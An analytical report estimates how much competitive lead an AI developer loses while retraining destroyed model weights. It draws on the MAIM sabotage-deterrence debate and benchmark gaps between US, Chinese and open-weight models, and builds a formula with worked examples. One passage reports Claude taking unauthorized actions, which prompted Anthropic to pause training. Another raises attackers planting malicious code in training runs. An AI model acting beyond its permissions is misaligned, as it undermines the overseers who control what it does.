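# How much of its lead an AI developer loses while it rebuilds destroyed model weights

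## The scenario and the terms an estimate needs

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that the model needs in order to run. The companies that build the most capable models compete closely, and observers measure the gaps between them in months or in points on a capability scale. A company that lost the weights of its best models would have to train them again while its competitors kept improving. How much of its lead survived would depend on how long the rebuilding took, how far behind the competitors were at the start, how fast they improved in the meantime, and what the company learned while it rebuilt. Governments also have an interest in the answer, because some writers on AI policy expect states to sabotage one another's AI projects.

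### What the developer loses and what it keeps

In this scenario, the leader, meaning the developer with the best model, loses every copy of the weights of its best models, including partly trained versions it had saved. It keeps its staff, code, training data, computers and training recipes, which record the steps it ran, their order and their settings. The cause of the loss does not affect the estimate. The estimate does not cover a disaster that also destroyed the computers, because the speed of recovery would then depend on the supply of chips and electricity.

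RAND, a US policy research organization, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a neural network passes information through layers of connected nodes, and each weight is the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. Because engineers don't choose the weights themselves, they can't recreate them from the code or the training recipe, and the developer has to run the training again. Training is partly random, so the second run would produce different weights, and its success should be judged by whether the new model performs as well as the old one. The rebuild delay is the time from the loss until the developer again has a model as good as the one it lost.

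Training takes months because the work is large and much of it has to happen in sequence. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large amount of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, developers refine the model with further training and test it, repeating both until the results are satisfactory. These last stages can be fairly quick. When OpenAI had finished pre-training a new model in March 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a launch was likely within weeks.

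The way developers now train models makes the loss worse than the length of one pre-training run suggests. More of the recent improvement in models has come from post-training, and less from making the models bigger. Developers also keep updating a large model through successive rounds of training without repeating the pre-training, so capabilities accumulate in one set of weights. A developer with no surviving copy has to repeat all of that training or find a faster way to reach the same capabilities.

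An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights to itself, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. The leader in this scenario has closed weights. A popular open-weight model is very unlikely to be lost this way, because thousands of other people would have copies.

### Where the question comes from

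Much of the interest in deliberate damage to a leading AI project comes from a proposal about deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, endangers its rivals because it may lose control of the system or may keep control and dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. They also argue that because sabotage is much easier than protecting a giant data center, every state should expect it, which should discourage any state from trying to build superintelligence. They describe an escalating series of actions, from espionage to covert sabotage, which includes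 tampering with model weights, then open cyberattacks and finally military strikes.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticized the analogy on many grounds, including unclear red lines and the difficulty of knowing who was responsible. One objection bears directly on a rebuild. The case for MAIM assumes that one state can get far ahead, and they saw little sign of that. They argued that progress between 2022 and 2025 had come at a manageable pace, with China "only about six months behind". A reader defending the proposal replied beneath the article, agreeing that the gap between states was what mattered but arguing that a short gap in time could become a wide gap in capability if progress sped up.

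The gap remains central to Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Delaney wrote that there is no threshold that would give the United States supremacy if it got there a week before China. The review counts attacks as MAIM only if they delay American AI development by at least six months. Delaney put the chance of such attacks at about 60% if China already expected a US superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless.

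The participants had a lead of about six months and a delay of at least six months, but they did not work out how the delay would affect the lead. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on security for AI developers, raised the same problem from the victim's side in *Security* (2025). She asked how long the leading US effort would need to become competitive again after sabotage. She said it might take days, weeks or months, and added, "We don't really know what that time is."

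### Why the delay needs a gap beside it

The same delay can erase a developer's lead or only reduce it, depending on how far behind the other developers are. Suppose, as a rough simplification, that the leader makes no progress for six months and then resumes at its old level, while each follower (any developer behind the leader) advances as fast as the leader did over the same ground. A follower that began two months behind catches up after two months and is four months ahead when the leader resumes. A follower that began a year behind is still six months behind.

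Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disclosed a much shorter delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Unlike a developer that had lost its weights, Anthropic could still sell and work with all its existing models during the pause.

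Followers come in three kinds, and the same loss means something different against each.

The leader's closest rivals are other labs in its own country. A company that loses ground to them loses customers and rank, but the country as a whole may be barely affected.

Governments care about labs backed by a trailing state, which at present are mainly Chinese labs. These labs are the followers in the MAIM debate. The relevant lead there is a country's, so the leading country's best surviving model may come from a company that lost nothing.

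Open-weight developers are the third kind. When one of them reaches a level of capability, everyone gets it, including the developer that lost its weights. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the gap were similar for other abilities, then by the end of a long enough rebuild, anyone could download a model as capable as the one the leader lost. Many Chinese labs publish their weights, so a single company can be both a state's champion and an open-weight developer, and belong in both comparisons.

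### Three rebuild delays

No leading developer has reported losing its best weights, so there is no rebuild to measure. Outsiders also know little about how the leading companies train their models. The three values below are assumptions chosen to span the likely range, with a separate estimate for each.

| Rebuild delay | Case | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Clean rerun | The developer repeats a known recipe on plenty of chips and nothing serious goes wrong |
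| 6 months | Rerun with ordinary trouble | The same recipe, with hardware faults, a disappointing run or two, and time to secure the systems |
| 12 months | Rebuild with missing parts | The developer must also recreate training data and software tools, contrary to the basic scenario, in which they survive |

The best public evidence on how long a clean rerun takes comes from a small model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the training time for the flagship open model of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. About 56 days passed from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pre-training took about 47 of those days and post-training about 9. The count covers training with the team's best recipe and excludes the research that produced it, so it roughly approximates a developer repeating known steps. It is best read as a minimum for the leader, whose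 models are far larger.

Three months may be optimistic. The research organization Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. On that trend, it would be roughly seven and a half months at the end of 2026 and would reach a practical ceiling of about 8.6 months around May 2027, though the date it reaches the ceiling is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A leader whose lost model took seven and a half months to train could still finish in three if it gave the rerun more chips than the original had. Epoch AI also estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year, so a recipe with a year of improvements would shorten that run to two and a half months on the same chips. The developer can use that improvement to rebuild faster or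 to build a better model, and an analyst who counts it in full for both will understate the damage.

The six-month case allows for problems that even well-run projects have. The Olmo team lost at least a day to unstable machines in a final training stage of about five days. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs, so a developer may follow its recipe faithfully and get a worse model. Improving security would also take time, since few companies would restart training on systems that had just failed to protect their weights. Anthropic's six weeks are a rough guide to how long that work would take. Adding them to a clean rerun brings the total to four and a half months, before any other delays.

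Staff would also have other work. Earlier in 2026, after its model Claude took unauthorized actions, Anthropic paused some training environments to add monitoring and strengthen the sealed-off systems in which models run. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pre-training researchers safeguard and security work. A rebuild would need people with those skills.

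A twelve-month rebuild allows for the possibility that the developer lost more than it first thought. Collecting and cleaning training data takes a lot of human labor, and extra chips do little to speed it up. Post-training increasingly uses synthetic data generated by algorithms or simulations. A developer that relied on its own best model to produce this data, or to check its code, would have lost that model too. If training took close to Epoch AI's ceiling of 8.6 months, a twelve-month total would leave a little over three months to replace what was missing.

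A surviving copy would shorten all three delays, possibly to days. The first places to look would be an offline backup and a cloud company that runs the model for its own customers. Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to confine them to data centers over time. Doing so makes theft harder but also removes stray copies that might help a developer without a backup recover. A copy of a partly trained model would help less. For Olmo 3, a surviving pre-trained version would have cut the work from 56 days to about 9, but the same kind of copy would save a smaller share of the work for a leading model that owes more of its ability to post-training. The developer would also need to check any copy before using it. Delaney raises the possibility that an attacker could plant malicious code in a rival's training runs,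 or merely claim to have done so, and leave the owner unable to trust its own models for sensitive work.

### From a delay to a lost lead

Converting a delay into a lost lead requires a measure of capability and a few more terms. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, estimated from the model's results on many standard tests (benchmarks). A developer's pace is the number of index points its best model gains in a year. The pack is the group of developers within about a year of the best model. The leader's lead over a follower can be a number of points or a number of months, and there are two ways to count the months. In an invented example, the leader scores 160 and a follower scores 150. If the leader reached 150 five months ago, the backward-looking gap is five months. If the follower gains 15 points a year, it will reach 160 in eight months, so the forward-looking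 gap is eight months. Retained progress means the improvements in method that the leader keeps or makes during the rebuild and puts into the rebuilt model.

The first step in the estimate is to measure the gap between the leader and each follower. The second is to convert the rebuild delay into lost points and months, assuming the leader comes back exactly where it was. That loss is then reduced by retained progress and whatever the leader can borrow from other developers' models, and adjusted for followers that speed up or slow down during the rebuild. The same calculation is done for the leader's country, whose other companies still have their weights. The last steps are to compare the result with the experience of developers that did fall behind, and to ask whether the months lost would matter.

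## Measure how far behind each follower is

In the invented example above, a lead of ten ECI points was a backward-looking gap of five months and a forward-looking gap of eight. The two figures differ because the leader covered those points at 24 a year and the follower is covering them at 15:

- backward-looking gap in months = 12 × points between the two ÷ the leader's past pace
- forward-looking gap in months = 12 × points between the two ÷ the follower's future pace

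The two gaps would be equal if the follower climbed over the same points as fast as the leader did. If the follower climbs faster, its forward-looking gap is shorter.

Once a follower has caught up, an analyst can assign the gap to either the leader's release date or the follower's. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several benchmarks 4.3 months later. Those 4.3 months are the forward-looking gap as of September 2024 and the backward-looking gap as of January 2025.

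Published figures are usually backward-looking, because they require only past results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), treats the forward-looking gap as a forecast that depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much new AI speeds up research. A rebuild estimate still needs that forecast, because the follower keeps improving while the leader retrains its old model, and the forward-looking gap is the time the follower needs to reach that model's level.

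### How testers reduce many results to one score

Measuring the gap between two models in points requires combining each model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI does this for the ECI with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers.

Epoch AI estimates two numbers for each benchmark. The difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%. The slope is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that point, so a benchmark with a steep slope is good at separating models of similar ability. Each model gets one number, its capability. The expected score follows from all three:

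- expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A fitting program then adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope together until the expected scores come as close as possible to the real ones.

Anthropic built its own index the same way, and scaling01 uses it as an example. On Anthropic's scale, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a difficulty slightly below 130. Claude 3 Opus has a capability a little lower than that, so it should score just under 50%. It actually scored 50.4%.

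With this method, a model doesn't need a result on every benchmark, and the tester has less freedom to favor some benchmarks over others. A test that nearly every model passes has little effect on the estimate, because the curve is almost flat near 100%.

The scores are still rough. In May 2026 Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 158.2, with an uncertainty range of 155.4 to 165.8. It put Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. The ranges overlap even though the scores are more than six points apart.

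Scores also move when Epoch AI adds results and refits its statistical model. In October 2025 Epoch AI scored OpenAI's o3 at about 144 and GPT-5 at 150. By May 2026 o3 had risen to about 147 and GPT-5 was still at 150, which halved the gap although neither model had changed. An analyst should take the leader's and the follower's scores from the same edition of the index.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes an Intelligence Index. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the index as a weighted average of ten evaluations that focus on economically useful work. The analyst scaling01 objects that people choose the weights, that tests of agents and short coding tasks make up 58% of the total, and that the average ignores how hard each benchmark is. The analyst thinks the index ranks models well on everyday usefulness but is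 a poor guide to general capability. The index also runs from 0 to 100, so score differences shrink as models approach the top.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, uses a simpler form of item response theory, with no slope. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated a difficulty for each task. A model's chance of solving a task depends only on its capability minus that difficulty. CAISI gives equal weight to five subject areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fits a trend line through each country's best models.

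On CAISI's scale, each 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

CAISI also runs the tests itself, on servers where it has installed the open weights. Developers could not easily train for two of the tests. In PortBench, which CAISI has not published, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a limited number of outsiders may have seen.

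### Open-weight models

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. In October 2025, it had estimated a gap of three months, or about 7 points.

Epoch AI's scores and release dates reconcile the two halves of the May figure. The halves look inconsistent because Epoch AI compares 8 points with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

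| Release date | Model | ECI | Months before Kimi K2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 8.4 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 5.0 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 2.4 |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 1.5 |
| April 20, 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6 | 0 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | GPT-5.5 came out three days later |

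The best score rises in steps because developers release models only every few weeks or months. It hardly changed between August and mid-November 2025. It rose 8 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and nearly all of that gain came in the five months from the release of Gemini 3 Pro to the release of GPT-5.5.

Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5, so the first closed model to match or beat it was Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. The gap in months therefore excludes the flat stretch from August to November. Kimi K2.6 scored 6.6 points below GPT-5.5. For this one model, the gaps of about five months and 7 points are close to Epoch AI's average over several open-weight models.

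The steps also leave some choices to the analyst. Kimi K2.6 is 8.4 months behind if the analyst dates it by the closed model just below it, and five months behind if the analyst uses the one just above it. A third option is to fit a smooth line through each group of models and measure the distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this because it treats both groups alike, though a smooth line can hide a sudden change in either group.

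The steps make it risky to calculate a pace from a single gap. Eight points works out to 24 points a year over four months, but to less than 12 over the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A fit through many releases is safer.

Open-weight models are further behind in some skills than they are on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reported on October 16, 2026 that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

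The gap also depends on whether developers could see the test. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long after a closed model an open-weight model reached each of a series of score levels, usually five percentage points apart. Open-weight models trailed by about four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and about eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public test, and some may fail to remove the test's own questions from their training data. Both raise scores without a matching rise in general ability, which would explain a shorter gap on public tests.

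However, the private figure may be too high. People who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to protect the questions, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which could have raised the closed models' results. The answer probably lies between the public and private figures, nearer the private one.

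In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research company SemiAnalysis ran most of their tests themselves and chose newer benchmarks to limit memorization. They found that Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They argue that open-weight developers match each new generation of methods in half the time the previous one took. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the era of AI agents.

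In the 17-benchmark comparison, by contrast, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. The two analyses measured different things. SemiAnalysis timed how long followers took to match the first model of each era, while the 17-benchmark comparison also included the performance levels that closed models reached later.

SemiAnalysis also gives a reason to be careful with its own scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score above Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the better tools around Anthropic's model and partly to how easily developers can train for public tests.

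### Chinese developers

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and limiting the 17-benchmark comparison to Chinese models leaves its recent results almost unchanged.

The best-documented of the long estimates is CAISI's, which puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 8 months behind. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On the tests CAISI had chosen in advance, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It was within a few percentage points of GPT-5.5 on public mathematics tests, but it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench and 46% against 79% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

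CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a shorter gap. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were two months old or less. In cybersecurity, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, a gap of a little over four months. The difference was again large on PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected users, scored 80%.

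yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated the same kind of gap on the Artificial Analysis index. For each open-weight model that set a record, yaroslavvb looked for the earliest closed model with an equal or higher score. The result was 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

The measured gap depends a lot on the method. The table gives backward-looking gaps in months for three Chinese models, and a dash means that none of the evaluations above gives a figure.

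| Model | Developer's own results | Artificial Analysis index | ECI | CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2 | 2.2 | – | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 0.6 to 2 | 3.4 | – | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | – | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 to 5.3 | – |

The figures for Kimi K3 come from scaling01, who examined the model just after Moonshot announced it on July 16, 2026. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, long documents or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

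Kimi K3's place on the Artificial Analysis index suggested an ECI score of about 158.3. When scaling01 calculated the ECI directly from the available benchmark results, the score was 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. This preliminary score put Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5.3 months earlier, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier. Fitted trend lines gave a slightly longer backward-looking gap of 6.1 months.

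To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 projected when Chinese developers would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. The model had no ECI score, so scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures into a score of about 161. Moonshot, which had been gaining 13.8 points a year, would reach 161 around December 23, 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement. Z.ai, which had been gaining 16.2 points a year, would reach it around December 31, 8.8 months after the announcement. A trend line through the best Chinese models as a group reached 161 in March 2027, a gap of 11 months with a 90% interval of 8.7 to 14.4 months.

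All of these forward-looking figures count from April 7, but a developer that lost its weights would want to know how long its follower still needed from the day of the loss. Counted from July 16, when Kimi K3 came out, the remaining wait was 5.3 months for Moonshot, 5.5 for Z.ai and 7.7 for the Chinese group. Using the April 7 figures in a rebuild estimate from that date would overstate the leader's remaining lead by about three months.

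CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July but did not estimate its gap in months. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the strongest US models completed 28.5.

Some of the newest comparisons give the performance gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence showing that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that the gap had fallen to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash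 in September. It also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures for the first half of the year were several times larger.

An analyst can't convert such percentages into months, because their size depends on the scale. GPT-5's ECI score is about 5% below GPT-5.5's, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to close that gap. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 50 instead of 150 and kept every difference the same, the 5% would have become 14%. Percentage gaps on ordinary tests are also unreliable because they shrink as scores approach 100, even if the follower is no closer on harder work. In the same evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 3 percentage points on one mathematics test and by 34 on PortBench.

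China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who said that China had been two to three years behind and was now about two to three months behind. His estimate matches the Artificial Analysis figures and is much shorter than CAISI's, but he gave no method for it. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), a Tom's Hardware article, warned that Chinese models may instead fall up to nine months behind because of pressures that include export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Zhang's figure is an opinion, and nine months is the upper limit of a possible future gap. Neither should replace a tested gap, but they show how wide the disagreement was at the end of 2026.

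For Chinese and open-weight developers, six months is a reasonable middle value for the backward-looking gap. It is halfway between Epoch AI's four months and CAISI's eight, and it matches CAISI's result for GLM-5.2. Dividing Epoch AI's 8-point gap by the Chinese developers' own pace gives a forward-looking gap of about six months at Z.ai's 16.2 points a year, or about seven at Moonshot's 13.8.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

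The three leading US companies are much closer together. In the spring of 2026 their best public models were within a little over three ECI points of one another. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 156.6 in February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached 156.2 in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.4 a week later.

In the autumn of 2026, first place on the Artificial Analysis index passed from Google to Anthropic in less than three weeks. On October 28, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, though only selected users had access to the model. On November 17, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

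From these dates, we can only estimate that the gap is a matter of weeks. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, so a developer one release behind is usually less than two months behind. One month is a fair middle estimate in both directions.

The ranking is also a poor basis for long forecasts. In July, scaling01's trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index showed Google already behind the Chinese developers and losing ground, but three months later Google was first. On the ECI, including Mythos Preview raised the estimate of Anthropic's pace by more than a third, from 18 points a year to 25. A leader about to release a model can look weaker than it is, and a developer that has just released one looks stronger.

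Public scores also leave out models that a company has finished but not released. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, although scaling01 notes that it may not have been the same version. On February 24, the best public score was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 156.6, about 4 points below the estimate for Mythos Preview. At OpenAI's pace of 14.3 points a year, that gap is a lead of nearly four months, which outsiders could not see. The general public did not get a comparable model until Claude Fable 5 in June.

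Long delays between training and release have happened before. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI. If Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview in mid-February, 114 days passed before the release of Fable 5.

When measuring the gap between two developers, the difference between their release delays matters more than either delay alone. If a US company holds a model for four months before releasing it and a Chinese company holds one for a month, the true gap is three months longer than the gap between their public releases. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by US companies could add about a month to the gap. Counting from the day Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview would lengthen the forecasts for Moonshot and Z.ai from just under nine months to about ten.

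Companies hold back different amounts at different times, so no fixed correction works for every comparison. An outside analyst can add one to three months to a public gap and label the addition a guess. The developer that lost its weights can do better, because it knows the score of its best unreleased model. It should use that score, since the loss would include that model too.

### The gaps to use

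All figures in the table below are in months and cover only released or announced models, not those that companies have held back. The figures for US companies are estimates based on the order and timing of releases. The forward-looking gaps for Kimi K3 start from the day Moonshot announced it. A dash means that the source gives no forward-looking figure and the points needed to calculate one are missing.

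| Follower | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap | Source | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another leading US company | Less than 2, middle value 1 | Less than 2, middle value 1 | Release dates and Artificial Analysis rankings | October to November 2026 |
| Open-weight models, overall | 4 | 6 to 7, calculated from 8 points | Epoch AI, with paces from scaling01 | May and July 2026 |
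| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | – | Epoch AI | October 2026 |
| Open-weight models, public tests | 4 to 6 | – | 17-benchmark comparison | 2026 |
| Open-weight models, private tests | 8 to 10 | – | 17-benchmark comparison | 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | – | CAISI | May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | – | CAISI | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | 5.3 for Moonshot, 7.7 for Chinese developers as a group | scaling01 | July 2026 |

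## Convert the rebuild delay into lost lead

If the leader learns nothing during the rebuild and the follower keeps its usual pace, the forward-looking gap is the longest rebuild the leader can afford. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, so a fuller estimate uses six numbers:

- G, the gap in points at the moment of loss, counted from the best model the leader lost, released or not
- D, the rebuild delay
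- u, the retained progress, in points
- f, the follower's pace during the rebuild
- f0, the pace the follower would have had if nothing had happened
- p, the leader's normal pace

Paces are in points per year, so D has to be in years. A six-month rebuild is 0.5.

### The formula

Set the follower's score on the day of the loss to zero. The lost model is then at G. When the rebuild ends, the leader has a model at G + u and the follower has climbed to f × D. The lead afterwards is the difference:

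- lead afterwards = G + u − f × D

The formula applies to the day the rebuilt model is ready. A negative result means that the follower has overtaken the leader by then. Until that day the leader has no comparable model to run, so in practice the follower is ahead for the whole delay, even if the leader regains the lead once the rebuild is finished.

Setting the lead to zero and solving for D gives the break-even point:

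- longest rebuild that keeps the leader in front = (G + u) ÷ f

Without retained progress this is G ÷ f, which is the forward-looking gap.

Being overtaken is only one way to measure the damage. A leader can stay in front and still have lost most of its advantage, so the second calculation compares the result with a world in which the weights survived. In that world the leader gains p × D and the follower gains f0 × D, and the lead becomes G + (p − f0) × D. Subtracting the lead afterwards gives:

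- lost lead = p × D − u − (f0 − f) × D

If the leader retains nothing and the follower's pace doesn't change, the loss is p × D, the progress the leader would have made in the time it spent rebuilding. So by default, the leader loses a month of lead for each month of rebuilding. The leader's retained progress and any slowdown among followers reduce the loss. If followers speed up instead, f is larger than f0 and the last term adds to the loss.

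These are months of the leader's own progress, and a follower may need more or less time to cover the same points. For example, a leader that gains 18 points a year loses 9 points of progress in a six-month rebuild, and a follower gaining 14 points a year would need 7.7 months to cover them.

The lost lead does not depend on G, so the leader loses the same number of points in a rebuild of a given length whether the follower is close or far behind. The lead afterwards does not depend on p, so an analyst who only wants to know whether a follower will overtake can ignore how fast the leader was moving, except where that helps to estimate u.

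### A worked example

Suppose the lost model scored 160, the follower's best model scores 155, and the leader normally gains 18 points a year and the follower 14. These rates are close to those scaling01 estimated for Anthropic without Mythos Preview and for OpenAI. The five-point gap matches a recent one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* for November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169.

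During a three-month rebuild, the follower gains 3.5 points, a quarter of its annual 14, and reaches 158.5. The leader finishes the rebuild at 160, 1.5 points ahead. If it had kept its weights, it would have reached 164.5 and led by 6, so the rebuild reduced its lead by 4.5 points.

| Rebuild delay | Follower's score at the end | Lead afterwards | Lead if nothing had happened | Lost lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
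| 3 months | 158.5 | +1.5 | +6 | 4.5 |
| 4 months | 159.7 | +0.3 | +6.3 | 6 |
| 6 months | 162 | −2 | +7 | 9 |
| 12 months | 169 | −9 | +9 | 18 |

In the four-month row, the leader stays just ahead. It covered the last five points in 3.3 months (the backward-looking gap), but the follower will need 4.3 months to cover them (the forward-looking gap), slightly longer than the rebuild takes.

Now suppose the leader makes half its normal progress during a six-month rebuild and includes that progress in the new model. It gains 4.5 points, half of the usual 9, and returns at 164.5 against the follower's 162. It leads by 2.5 points instead of trailing by 2, and the lost lead falls from 9 points to 4.5.

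Retained progress also changes the break-even point, but u grows with the length of the rebuild. Fixing it at 4.5 points would put the break-even point too early, at (5 + 4.5) ÷ 14 years, or 8.1 months. If the leader keeps retaining progress at 9 points a year, the follower closes the gap at only 5 points a year and needs 12 months. A leader that retained 78% of its normal progress would improve its recipe at 14 points a year, as fast as the follower's models improve, so this follower would never catch it.

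After the rebuild, the leader advances 18 points a year and the follower 14, so the leader gains 4 points a year on the follower. It needs six months to draw level from a deficit of 2 points and more than two years from a deficit of 9. For as long as those paces hold, it stays 9 or 18 points, respectively, below where it would have been without the loss.

### Three followers in July 2026

A calculation with real developers needs scores from one date and one edition of the index. Epoch AI published a full set based on its data of September 1, 2026. The best model on July 16, the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. The table covers a hypothetical case in which Anthropic lost Fable 5 that day and retained no progress, while its followers continued at the paces scaling01 had estimated. Gaps are rounded to the nearest half point and paces to the nearest whole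 point.

| Follower | Its best model | Gap in points | Pace | Break-even rebuild | Lead after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same-country rival: OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 1 | 14 | 0.9 months | −2.5 | −6 | −13 |
| Chinese lab: Z.ai | GLM-5.2, 152.0 | 10.5 | 16 | 7.9 months | +6.5 | +2.5 | −5.5 |
| Best open-weight model: Moonshot | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5 | 14 | 4.3 months | +1.5 | −2 | −9 |

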